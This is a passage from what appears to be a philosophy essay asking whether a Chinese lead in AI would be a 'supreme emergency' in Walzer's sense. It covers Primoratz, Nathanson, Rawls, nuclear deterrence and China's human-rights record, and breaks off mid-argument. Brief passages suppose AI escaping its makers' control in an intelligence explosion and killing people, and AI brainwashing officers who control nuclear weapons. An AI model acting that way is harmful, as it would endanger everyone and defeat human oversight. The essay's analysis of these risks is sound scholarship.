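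Advocates of the emergency argument compare the loss of self-government to enslavement, but on Primoratz's view the argument would fail even if the comparison were accurate. They could answer that rule enforced by machines would leave no hope of being freed. This has some force, since the finality of extermination is one of Primoratz's two reasons for treating it as a special case. His other reason, that life under a tyrant is better than death, would still apply.

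Primoratz replaces enslavement with ethnic cleansing, which Walzer never discusses. He uses the definition of the Bosnian legal scholar Dražen Petrović: a policy of systematically eliminating a group from a territory because of its religion, ethnicity or nationality. A people driven from its land loses the place where its customs and institutions can develop, and Primoratz thinks this ends its common life almost as completely as massacre would. The prominent warnings about Chinese AI do not include the ethnic cleansing of Americans.

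A test that admits only extermination and expulsion is clear, which is a large part of its appeal, but it may be too strict. If an occupier kept a people alive for generations as forced labourers on their own land, Primoratz would give them no exemption, and many readers will find that hard to accept.

### Horror as evidence

Stephen Nathanson, whose account Primoratz follows closely, distinguishes a broad and a narrow reading of Walzer. On the broad reading, a supreme emergency is a threat to civilised values, which people recognise by the horror they feel. On the narrow reading, it is a threat to exterminate or enslave a nation, and an outsider can check whether such a threat exists.

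Nathanson argues against the broad reading on the grounds that horror does not single out the Nazis. Vivid accounts of Japanese atrocities also produce it, as do survivors' stories of the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities. People who live for years under a brutal government are also likely to see their situation as a supreme emergency, and he doubts that Walzer could show why they are wrong. Primoratz agrees that if Walzer offered nothing more than horror as a standard, an emergency would be "in the eye of the beholder".

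Much of the alarm about AI fits only the broad reading. Aschenbrenner describes a horrifying dictator whose robot soldiers never disobey, but he leaves open whether anyone will be massacred or enslaved. A Chinese reader could feel a similar horror at an American president with "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. Nathanson makes the same point about Osama bin Laden's supporters, who probably saw Western culture as a threat to everything decent in their lives.

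Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, also accuses Walzer of inconsistency. Walzer condemns terrorism categorically and defines it as the indiscriminate killing of civilians for a political goal, but the early British raids on German cities fit that definition. Walzer had already conceded, in a remark added to an essay on terrorism (quoted in Primoratz), that terrorism by a group without a state might be justified in a supreme emergency, but only against a threat of genocide. He thought recent terrorists had been "reaching for political success" rather than trying to avoid a disaster. If a stateless people has to face genocide before it may attack civilians, it is hard to see why a government should be allowed to attack them for less. By that standard, no outcome of an AI race short of mass killing would count as a supreme emergency.

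### What a community has to lose

Walzer holds that a community must not lose its "ongoingness". He describes that loss as "the disappearance of people like us" and does not count changes to a people's borders, prestige or form of government as part of it.

The exclusion of government is the biggest problem for the emergency argument, because the fear is that China would end democracy in other countries. In the 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer shows how much political change he thinks a people can undergo when he defends the Allies' political reconstruction of Germany and Japan after 1945. The American occupiers of Japan imposed a constitution with an article on the equality of the sexes, and sixty years later some on the Japanese right wanted to repeal that article. Walzer thinks the possibility of repeal vindicates the Americans, because they left the Japanese able to decide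 the matter for themselves. The Germans and the Japanese went several years without governing themselves, but both plainly survived as peoples.

But these occupiers meant to leave, and Walzer thinks that outsiders who replace a murderous government may change a country's politics but not its culture. A conqueror who intended to stay and remake how people lived would threaten much more. So a community can survive losing self-government, though a long and intrusive occupation might end it.

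Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, argues that Walzer values a community only for what it does for its members, against critics who say he cares more about communities than about the people in them. A community gives its members a moral world and shapes who they are, so each of them has an interest of the highest order in belonging to an autonomous one. On this account, losing self-government harms every citizen directly, which is the best support for the claim that the threat is severe enough to be a supreme emergency. The account doesn't support the same claim about losing primacy, because New Zealanders have everything that Reiner says a community provides even though New Zealand has never been a great power.

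Sorell (2013), in *Walzer on Community and Emergency*, thinks Walzer has an exaggerated sympathy for ways of life, "even highly illiberal ones". Walzer would let even an illiberal government dirty its hands to defend its people's way of life, as long as it does not rely on murder, slavery or significant coercion. His view would give many illiberal societies as good a claim to protection as the United States has. If Sorell is right, an American who appeals to "our way of life" also has to explain what people would suffer if it ended.

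Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether the stakes are the extinction of a society or of a whole civilisation. Advocates of the AI race differ on what is at stake. Aschenbrenner fears for the "free world", which is something like a civilisation, while most of the officials worry about the position of one country. If a civilisation has to be at stake, even the conquest of the United States might not qualify as a supreme emergency unless other free countries fell with it.

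Waldron also reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are so high that ordinary restraints are no longer viable, not as proposing a change to the laws of war. A country that has fallen behind in AI but still has its courts, elections and army is nowhere near that point.

### Six things a state might lose

The table lists six possible results of a Chinese lead, with a historical comparison for each. The last two columns apply Walzer's and Primoratz's standards to these results, though neither wrote about AI.

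| Outcome for the losing state | Comparable case | By Walzer's standard | By Primoratz's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses markets | British industry after 1900 | No emergency | No moral disaster |
| It loses military superiority | Britain after 1945 | No emergency | No moral disaster |
| The rival coerces its allies | France and Czechoslovakia, 1938 | None for the state itself, though an ally might face one | Only if the ally's people face extermination or expulsion |
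| The rival dictates some of its policies | Finland in the Cold War | Probably no emergency | No moral disaster |
| It loses self-government | Estonia, 1940 to 1991 | Perhaps, at the lowest threshold | No moral disaster |
| The rival destroys its people | Carthage, 146 BC | Emergency | Moral disaster |

In 1900 Britain had the world's largest navy and empire. By 1956 it was weak enough that when it invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal, the United States could force it to withdraw, largely by threatening the pound. Britain had lost its primacy, and on that occasion a foreign power had dictated its policy. This was humiliating, but the British went on electing their own governments under the same constitution.

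Finland gave up more. For decades its leaders treated Soviet wishes as a limit on their foreign policy, and its newspapers often censored themselves, although the country kept its free elections. The Finns arguably lost part of their freedom. If that is enough to meet Walzer's lowest threshold, many other small countries that have lived under some pressure of this kind from a powerful neighbour would meet it too. The exemption would hardly be reserved for extreme cases if all of them had been entitled to kill civilians to escape that pressure.

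Estonia is the hardest case. The Soviet Union annexed it in 1940 and deported tens of thousands of its people, and it did not regain its independence until 1991. As Reiner notes, Henry Shue, another philosopher of war, separates a "physical" emergency, in which a people faces extermination or enslavement, from a "political" one, in which it loses its independence. Shue thinks the physical kind might count as a supreme emergency and the political kind would not. Walzer's position is less clear, because he values the freedom of communities as well as their survival. After fifty years of foreign rule, the Estonians still had their language and a national memory on which to build a state. It is much harder to say whether a people could do the same after fifty years under an occupier with superintelligence.

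The phrase "way of life" makes it easy to confuse losing primacy with losing political survival. Walzer used it for what ancestors develop and pass on to children, such as customs, institutions and beliefs. Someone might argue that a Chinese lead in technology threatens Americans' way of life because that way of life depends on their prosperity, which depends on leading the world in technology. Each step is plausible, but in this argument the phrase means being richer and stronger than everyone else.

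Primacy is a position among states that only one can hold at a time. If primacy counted as part of a people's way of life in Walzer's sense, every change of leading power would be an emergency for the declining power, and the wars over the balance of power that he condemned would be easy to justify. France dominated Europe under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon, lost that position both times, and is still recognisably France.

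### From an AI lead to domination

China could take away American self-government by force only if it had a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AGI is supposed to provide one. AGI would automate most or all labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up research and production and improve a government's decisions. The resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. An intelligence explosion could make even a small lead grow quickly.

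Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let one state dominate another. Progress may be continuous enough that a state with AI at level 30 would dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, dominance depends on the size of the gap, and coming second by a few months would not be a catastrophe. People who favour racing seem to imagine instead a level of capability at which AI suddenly lets its owner dominate everyone else, including a rival only one level behind.

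The leading state would also have to turn its advantage into weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many of the important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Even if an AI system quickly designed an excellent drone, the state would still have to build factories, find materials and train its army to use the drone. These delays would be shorter if AI also ran the factories, but the state would first have to build factories that AI could run.

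Meanwhile the losing state could catch up. Adding more computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make extending a lead harder than closing it. A company that is behind can also train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, or steal the better model. On a five-level security scale, AI companies in 2025 were generally thought to be at level two or three, and stopping the best-resourced states would take level five. Aschenbrenner feared that Chinese spies would use this weakness to erase an American lead, but American spies could presumably do the same to a Chinese lead unless China guarded its laboratories better.

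Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. AI might find more efficient ways of training AI, in which case the leader would not face the same diminishing returns, and it might help the leader prevent theft. But they also argue that a government has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that the faster AI improves in an intelligence explosion, the more likely it is that nobody will control it.

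If China lost control of its AI, the United States would escape Chinese domination, but the AI might kill Americans and Chinese alike. That threat would plainly meet the severity condition. Walzer's doctrine might even apply, because Sandin (2008) argues in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* that a version of it seems to cover threats without an enemy, though he doubts that the doctrine is defensible. But the danger comes from building such systems carelessly, and it would be just as severe if the laboratory were in California. It is therefore a poor reason to fear a Chinese lead in particular.

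Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their doubts to revise the table of payoffs for a race. They reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which is no more than a state would get if neither raced, but they leave the payoff for the state that falls behind at 0. The emergency argument depends on the loser's payoff, and the same doubts ought to raise it, because losing is probably not a disaster if the winner probably cannot dominate anyone.

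### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

The United States has thousands of nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Aschenbrenner's example of what happens to an army that is decades behind, had none in 1991. The political scientist James Fearon explains why this difference matters in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND and commissioned jointly with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

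His example is North Korea. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite its enormous advantage in wealth and weapons, has not been able to make the Kim family give up the bomb. If North Korea can hold out against the United States, the United States should be able to hold out against a China with better AI.

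Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. A country would accept a very high risk to defend its own government, but probably a lower one to defend an ally on the other side of the world. An AI lead would therefore help China much more in a dispute over Taiwan than in an attempt to rule California.

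To escape this situation, the leading state would have to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. If ten American missile submarines were at sea and China had an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, its chance of sinking all ten would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. There would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived, and one submarine can destroy many cities. Even if China had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance that at least one survived would be about 10 per cent.

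Aschenbrenner's fear is strongest if the attempts are not independent. A new sensor that made the oceans transparent, for example, would expose every submarine at once. Fearon expects the threatened state to respond. It could use decoys, which multiply the objects an attacker has to track, or move its submarines into Lake Superior, where no enemy vessel could hunt them. It could even hide bombs inside the attacker's country. He admits that some of these measures would themselves be dangerous.

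He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a successful first strike. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that could not get its missiles through could smuggle in small bombs the way criminals smuggle drugs. He also seems to doubt that AGI would detect every smuggled bomb.

Fearon makes an exception for mind control. If an AI could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons, or the leaders who give them orders, he does not know what anyone could do about it. He also complains that sensible discussion of policy is impossible if people may credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow. That is a fair complaint about people who invent a new power whenever someone answers the last one. But a system much better at research than any human could well discover something Fearon has not thought of, and his list of countermeasures cannot rule this out.

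His best argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against real forces, so an attacker would have to risk its own cities on the accuracy of a simulation. This is true however good the attacker's AI is, so he doesn't need to predict what AI will be able to do. A reckless leader might take that risk anyway, but a state that is already winning would have little reason to.

Two other contributors to the collection worry more about what leaders believe. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on leaders' beliefs about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear forces. They are probably right about how frightened governments behave. But a government's fear that it is about to lose its deterrent does not make the loss more likely, and treating that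 fear as proof of an emergency would mean adopting the subjective reading that Nathanson and Primoratz reject.

### Disarming by cyberattack

A cyberattack using AI might disarm a nuclear state without physical strikes, by disabling communications between leaders and their forces or by damaging the weapons themselves. Fearon replies that cutting communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government. He also expects states to separate their nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks.

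Separation from the internet does not guarantee protection. Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium, which fits Fearon's view that the damage would probably be temporary.

AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute test how well models can break into computers, typically by having a model look for a flaw in a piece of software or work its way through a simulated company network. A high score would be a good reason to worry about attacks on companies, and perhaps on power grids and hospitals. It would be much weaker evidence that a model could break into nuclear command systems, whose designs are secret and which governments keep largely separate from ordinary networks.

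The two tasks also differ in how much failure they allow. A model that broke into one target in three would be very useful to a criminal, who can try again, but a state trying to disarm a nuclear power has to succeed against every target on the first attempt.

Fearon adds that better cyberattacks could make governments more cautious. A commander who suspects that the enemy has penetrated his systems cannot be sure that a complicated operation will work, and when something fails he may not know whether the enemy or his own side caused it. But this uncertainty restrains both sides only if they are about equally exposed.

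Very fast progress in AI would be a bigger problem for Fearon's argument than any single test result. His confidence depends on countermeasures, but governments usually take years to rebuild a military communications system. If AI improved much faster than that, an attacker could have a significant advantage for a while. Fearon allows for something like this in conventional war, writing that an AI able to remove every enemy intrusion from its own side's systems while disabling the enemy's could greatly help an army "at least in the short run". He does not know whether that is realistic.

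### Countries without the bomb

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and depend on American protection. The United States has formally committed to defending Japan and South Korea, but is deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan. If anyone lost their self-government because of a Chinese lead in AI, it would probably be one of these three. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. But he also expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

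He mentions Nagorno-Karabakh, an enclave in Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians had governed since the 1990s, as a place where a lead in technology helped decide a war. Azerbaijan used drones to recapture much of the territory around it in 2020. It took the rest in September 2023, and within days more than 100,000 people, almost the whole Armenian population, had fled. Armenia calls this ethnic cleansing, which Azerbaijan denies. If Armenia is right, a state with an advantage in drones inflicted one of Primoratz's two moral disasters on the enclave's Armenians.

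A technological lead far short of superintelligence may be enough for a moral disaster if the victims are few and have no powerful protector. An American government could claim an emergency on Taiwan's behalf, much as Britain in 1940 fought for the rest of Europe as well as itself. To meet Primoratz's standard, it would have to show that the Taiwanese faced massacre or expulsion. Under Walzer's lowest threshold, the loss of their freedom might be enough. In either case, Taiwan would be the political community in danger, and the United States would risk losing an ally and some of its primacy.

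## Is an authoritarian AI rival comparable to Nazi Germany?

How bad it is to lose self-government depends on who takes it away. The United States occupied Japan for more than six years after 1945 and left it a democracy, whereas about a sixth of Poland's population died during a German occupation of less than six years. So anyone who says that a Chinese lead in AI would be a supreme emergency has to say what kind of victor China would be. Walzer's one full example of a victor that is bad enough is Nazi Germany. Aschenbrenner invites the comparison in Situational Awareness, writing that tyranny twice threatened the globe in the twentieth century and that nobody should think the threat has gone for good.

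### What made Nazism the standard

Walzer does not explain what was wrong with Nazism. He thinks his readers know, and that pointing to the experience of Nazi rule is enough. This is reasonable in a book about war, but it makes the doctrine hard to apply to other regimes, because readers have only one example, with many features, and have to work out which ones matter.

Walzer's descriptions suggest an answer. He calls Nazism both an ideology and a practice of domination. The ideology ranked peoples by race and denied some of them the right to live. Germany was already acting on it in occupied countries, and its armies were still advancing, so more peoples were about to be subjected to it. He also calls the evil "so potent and apparent" that there was never anything to do but fight it, so a fair-minded observer could see it without a theory. An enemy could have one or two of these features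 and be much less dangerous. A fanatical sect with no army has only the ideology, and many empires have conquered their neighbours without wanting to exterminate them.

In *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, Benbaji (2010) explains more exactly what set Nazi killing apart. He calls a killing dehumanising if the killer acts because he believes his victim has no moral worth, and also believes the killing serves a good end. A robber who shoots a guard usually believes neither. Benbaji thinks dehumanising murders are worse than ordinary ones.

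Benbaji uses this to defend Walzer against an objection by the philosopher Daniel Statman. The objection concerns a small, decent community that can escape extermination only by using weapons that will kill more innocent people than it has members. Statman thinks most people would allow the community to use them, yet a doctrine based on choosing the lesser evil seems to forbid it. Benbaji answers that the extermination could be the greater evil, even though it would kill fewer people, because of the contempt it expresses.

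On Benbaji's account, a regime is comparable to Nazi Germany if it kills people because it regards them as worthless, and thinks it is doing good. Repression for the sake of staying in power does not meet this test, however brutal it is. The victims might doubt that their killers' opinion of them matters so much, and Benbaji largely assumes that it does.

### What people knew in 1940

Much of what now makes Nazism the standard of comparison happened after Britain decided to bomb cities. Bomber Command received orders to do so in November 1940. German forces began the mass shootings of Jews in the Soviet Union in June 1941, and the first extermination camp, at Chełmno, began killing that December. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered six million Jews, most of whom were still alive when British crews first aimed at city centres.

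Walzer says he is speaking for people who saw Nazism as an ultimate threat at the time and still did a third of a century later. But a British minister in 1940 did not know about Auschwitz, as people looking back from 1977 did. If the threat was severe enough only because of the extermination camps, a minister who judged Nazism an ultimate threat in 1940 was right partly by luck.

Churchill still had considerable evidence of the threat Nazi Germany posed. In January 1939 Hitler had told the German parliament that a world war would bring the annihilation of the Jews in Europe. Germany overran seven countries between September 1939 and June 1940. After invading Poland, German units shot tens of thousands of civilians there, and the occupiers sealed the Warsaw ghetto in November 1940, in the same week as the Coventry raid. In August 1941, almost a year before the supreme emergency ended by Walzer's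 account, Churchill called the massacres in Russia "a crime without a name" in a radio broadcast.

If Britain was right about Nazism before the worst had happened, the fact that China has done nothing comparable so far is not a decisive objection to the emergency argument. But Germany's worst crimes continued what it was already doing in 1940, so an advocate of the argument needs to find conduct in China that points toward similar crimes.

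### Why Japan did not qualify

Imperial Japan shows that a regime can be very cruel without meeting Walzer's standard. The case for bombing Hiroshima looked strong because Truman's advisers thought the war might otherwise cause a million more American casualties. The capture of Okinawa alone had caused almost 80,000. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued that no man in his position could have failed to use a weapon that could save those lives.

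Walzer answers that the Americans had created this danger themselves. In 1940 the British could argue that the Germans would win and slaughter their opponents unless Britain bombed cities, but in 1945 the Americans could argue only that without the atomic bomb they would go on burning Japanese cities and then invade. They faced that choice because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and Walzer thinks they owed the Japanese an attempt to negotiate first. They could have tried signaling to Japan that Emperor Hirohito would not stand trial. According to Lawfare's *Hiroshima and the Myths of Military Targets and Unconditional Surrender*, Stimson himself recommended this at the Potsdam Conference, but Truman rejected the advice.

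This shows that the United States faced no emergency in 1945, when Japan had already lost. But Walzer also says that Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion". Nathanson finds this inconsistent because Japanese atrocities horrify people as Nazi ones do. In Primoratz's account of his argument, they were also systematic and on a large scale. The historical record supports him. Japanese troops murdered prisoners and civilians in Nanjing for weeks, army doctors experimented on living captives, and the war probably killed more than ten million Chinese.

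The best defence of Walzer is that the same enemy can create a supreme emergency for one country and not for another. Japan had no prospect of conquering the United States and did not plan to exterminate Americans, whatever it did in China. A Chinese government facing the same army in 1937 might have had a good claim to be in a supreme emergency. On this view, Walzer was right about Hiroshima but described Japan carelessly.

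Nathanson also charges that Walzer condemns terrorism but permits the British kind. *Terrorism and the Ethics of War*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Nathanson's book of the same name, answers that Walzer can be read as hesitantly suggesting a necessary wrong in one entirely exceptional case, against a uniquely diabolical enemy. This reading makes Walzer more consistent, but if the enemy really was unique, nobody can use the doctrine again, against China or anyone else.

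### An enemy who will not make peace

The philosopher John Rawls, who had fought in the Pacific as an infantryman, agreed with Walzer about Japan and explained more clearly why Germany was different. In *50 Years After Hiroshima* (1995), Rawls argued that democratic peoples at war may attack civilians directly only in an "extreme crisis". He thought Britain was in such a crisis while it stood alone, and that the crisis ended with the battle of Stalingrad at the latest. He thought the United States was never in one during its war with Japan.

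Rawls gave two reasons why Germany could not be allowed to win under any conditions. One was the history of constitutional democracy and its place in European culture. The other was "the peculiar evil of Nazism", which he explained by Hitler's refusal to accept any political relationship with his enemies. Rawls thought a democratic people might do better to accept defeat if the victor offered moderate terms, did not humiliate them, and looked forward to a workable political relationship. Hitler, however, meant to rule his enemies by terror, and he fought in Russia to destroy the Slavic peoples, leaving any survivors as serfs. When Goebbels and others protested that Germany could not win the war that way, Hitler refused to listen.

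This test is useful because outsiders can check whether a government can live with its former enemies. China mostly passes. It has normal relations with the United States, which it fought in Korea, and with Vietnam, which it invaded in 1979. It has also settled its borders with twelve of its fourteen land neighbours. The result is less clear for Taiwan. China offers the Taiwanese some autonomy under its rule, but it made a similar promise to Hong Kong and later curtailed the city's autonomy.

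Rawls also assumed that the country claiming the exemption was a decent democracy fighting an undemocratic state whose expansion had caused the war. If only such democracies may claim it, an American government could in principle claim it against China, but not the reverse. The emergency argument would then avoid the awkward result that both rivals can make it.

If the exemption is restricted to democracies, it covers Britain in 1941 but not the Soviet Union, a dictatorship whose inhabitants were among the people in the greatest danger from Germany. That is odd if the threat of extermination is what matters. Rawls says only that he is writing about democracies, not that undemocratic states lack the exemption. He also says that an extreme crisis depends on objective circumstances, so being a democracy would not entitle a government to decide for itself that it faces one.

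### The Soviet Union

Stalin's Soviet Union resembled Nazi Germany much more than China does now. It executed nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, deported whole peoples such as the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars, and imposed its rule on half of Europe. From 1949 it also had nuclear weapons. In 1959 the U.S. Congress passed a resolution that deplored the "enslavement" of a substantial part of the world's population by communist imperialism and listed mainland China among the captive nations.

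If enslavement in this sense met the severity condition, Soviet domination of Eastern Europe would have met it for about forty years. Yet few people in the West thought they were entitled to kill Soviet civilians to free Poland, and between 1989 and 1991 most of the peoples under that domination freed themselves with little fighting.

Walzer nevertheless called the nuclear stand-off a permanent supreme emergency, and his reasons matter for AI. His argument about city bombing depended on the evil of Nazism. He thought it highly plausible that Stalinism was a great evil too, but said that the case for deterrence did not depend on this. It was enough that a nation would lose values central to its independence if it surrendered. He thought it intolerable that advances in technology should put any nation at the mercy of a great power "willing to menace the world". A state can usually compensate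 for a military disadvantage, but a state without nuclear weapons has no defence against an enemy willing to use them.

Walzer's defense of nuclear deterrence is very nearly the argument for an AI emergency, with superintelligence in place of the bomb. It is the best support his book offers for that argument, and it does not require China to resemble Nazi Germany. But Walzer was defending a threat of retaliation. He thought "Better dead than Red" was not really a believable slogan, because it was hard to imagine that anyone preferred a nuclear holocaust to the spread of Soviet power. On this reasoning, a state could build its own AI to deter a rival, but to justify actually killing civilians, it would still need an argument about how evil the rival was.

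### The people China rules

The strongest evidence against the Chinese government concerns Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. From 2017 it detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps that it calls vocational training centres. The United Nations human rights office reported in August 2022 that allegations of torture and coercive birth control were credible, and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The region's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, according to official figures. The American government called the campaign genocide in January 2021. An unofficial tribunal in London reached the same conclusion in December 2021, based on the measures to prevent births.

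China says it was fighting terrorism, and Uyghur militants had killed civilians, including 31 people at Kunming railway station in 2014. In 2019 the government announced that all trainees had graduated, though researchers have found that many detainees were then sent to prison. The United Nations office did not use the word genocide, and neither it nor the tribunal reported a programme of mass killing.

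The campaign probably does not pass Benbaji's test. Some officials have compared religious extremism to an infection, and the camps plainly humiliated people. But the government claims that it wants to turn Uyghurs into loyal citizens, and it would have no reason to re-educate people it thought worthless. The campaign may still destroy the Uyghurs' common life, a loss that Walzer's word "ongoingness" describes rather well. If China's conduct creates a supreme emergency for anyone today, it does so for the Uyghurs.

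Aschenbrenner describes the CCP regime as founded on the worship of Mao, whom he calls perhaps the greatest totalitarian mass murderer in history, and quotes estimates of 40 to 80 million victims. Most of them died in the famine that Mao's policies caused between 1959 and 1961. The Party still honours Mao, which is disturbing, but it abandoned those policies decades ago. They are a poor basis for judging today's government, just as Stalin's policies were a poor basis for judging Gorbachev's.

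Hong Kong is a better guide to how China's present leaders would treat a free society under their control. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised to preserve the city's freedoms for fifty years from 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, and in 2024 a court jailed 45 democrats for up to ten years over an unofficial primary election. Hong Kong's people lost their free press and any chance of voting the government's opponents into power, but they were not massacred.

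Surveillance is the part of this record most relevant to AI. Human Rights Watch examined a police app used in Xinjiang and reported in 2019 that it flagged people who used too much electricity or avoided using their front doors. A government that already does this with crude software would presumably do more with better systems.

### Neighbours and distant states

Outside China's borders, Taiwan's 23 million people have the most to fear. A 2005 Chinese law authorises force against the island if it secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and China's armed forces have repeatedly held large exercises around it since August 2022. That month Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said the Taiwanese would need re-education after unification, an alarming term given China's re-education camps in Xinjiang.

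China has also bullied states that it does not claim as its own territory. It rejects a 2016 international ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and its coastguard has rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them. A border clash in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. When Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China imposed heavy tariffs on its barley and wine. These are serious grievances, but China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew within about a month. Germany conquered six countries between April and June 1940.

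The evidence that China endangers the United States is weak evidence that it wants to rule Americans, let alone exterminate them. American security agencies warned in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained access to the networks of power, water and transport companies and were ready to disrupt them in a conflict. China is also enlarging its nuclear arsenal. These actions are alarming, but one would expect them from a great power that might one day fight America over Taiwan.

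### AI and the limits on tyranny

A defender of the comparison can accept all this but reply that it describes China with today's technology. They can argue that AI would remove the limits that have always held tyrants back, so a fairly ordinary autocracy could become as dangerous as Hitler's.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it would improve the surveillance and propaganda that autocrats depend on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he added swarms of autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy to the tools autocrats could use. His central point was that dictators have to act through other people, most of whom will only go so far in cruelty, but an autocrat with enough AI would not need them. He worried most about the CCP because it combines advanced AI with an existing surveillance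 state. He also thought that the Chinese people were likely to suffer most from the CCP's use of AI, and that democracies and AI companies could abuse the same power.

Two events in 1989 give the argument some support. In May, General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. In October, the East German security forces let 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig. Obedient machines would have fired on the demonstrators in both cities if ordered to.

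But Xu's refusal did not save the protesters, because other commanders obeyed. The Nazis also found enough willing killers without robots. In July 1942, before a German police battalion shot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, its commander told his men that the older ones could step out if they did not feel up to it. About a dozen of some 500 did. The Nazi regime was exceptional because of its aims, and AI would not give another government the same aims.

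AI might even lead an autocrat to kill fewer people. Governments often shoot protesters because they failed to find and stop them earlier. A ruler who could identify every dissenter in advance, using the near-perfect lie detectors Aschenbrenner imagines, might rarely need to shoot anyone. Such a society would be horrifying because its people were enslaved, and the threat of enslavement can count as a supreme emergency under Walzer's criteria but not under Primoratz's.

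### What a regime is and what it could do

The comparison depends on whether a regime's character or its power makes the threat it poses severe. In the 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer wrote that states must respond to the evil that others are doing, and not to the evil "that they are capable of doing or have done in the past". He had in mind Iraq, where the Bush administration feared Saddam Hussein's weapons because of the kind of regime he ran, while nobody considered invading France for having weapons of mass destruction. Walzer thought that a government capable of massacre but not engaged in one called for containment, such as inspections and an embargo. He was writing about reasons to start a war, but killing civilians during a war needs an even stronger justification.

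Walzer's chapter on deterrence starts from power, but even there a threat seems to require both power and the willingness to use it. If the Nazis had governed only Liechtenstein, they would have been repulsive but not very dangerous to Britain, and the Dutch do not fear Britain's nuclear weapons. AI would multiply China's power but leave the character of its government much as it is.

An advocate can reply that a state's character hardly matters once it has enough power. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it difficult to resist the temptation to crush opposition. He may well be right, but "anyone" includes an American president, so this reply would give China and the United States the same grounds to claim a supreme emergency against each other.

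To avoid that conclusion, the advocate has to argue that Chinese rule would be far worse, and that again depends on China's record. Benbaji reads Walzer as asking what regime the Nazis would have established after winning. The nearest models for a country that China came to control with AI are Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Rule like Hong Kong's would be a terrible loss, but it would count as a supreme emergency, if at all, only at the lowest threshold of Walzer's doctrine. Rule like Xinjiang's, imposed on a whole foreign nation, would come much closer to what Walzer feared. But the people China has treated worst are those it regards as its own citizens, and its conduct towards countries it does not claim gives little sign that it intends to govern them in either way.

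## Does the prospect of permanent rule create a new ground for emergency?

Every past empire eventually lost a war, withdrew, fell apart or merged with the people it conquered. Some writers on AI think the technology could end this pattern through lock-in, in which a political order or set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it. If they are right, China might do unprecedented harm even as a fairly ordinary dictatorship, without resembling Nazi Germany, provided that its rule never ended.

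### How tyrannies end

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote an essay on the totalitarian threat for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" survived for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world had been lucky.

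Caplan thought a totalitarian state lasts only if each new set of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. While freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn tends to weaken their belief in the system. He therefore feared any technology that solved this problem of succession, and any move towards a world government, which would have no rivals to learn from.

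Rivals have also freed people directly. Sparta held the Messenians for some three centuries as helots, who farmed the land for Spartan masters. In 369 BC a Theban army that had beaten Sparta marched into Messenia, and the Messenians founded their own state.

### What AI would change

A tyranny can end because its servants desert it, its subjects revolt, its heirs change course or outsiders intervene, but AI might prevent all four.

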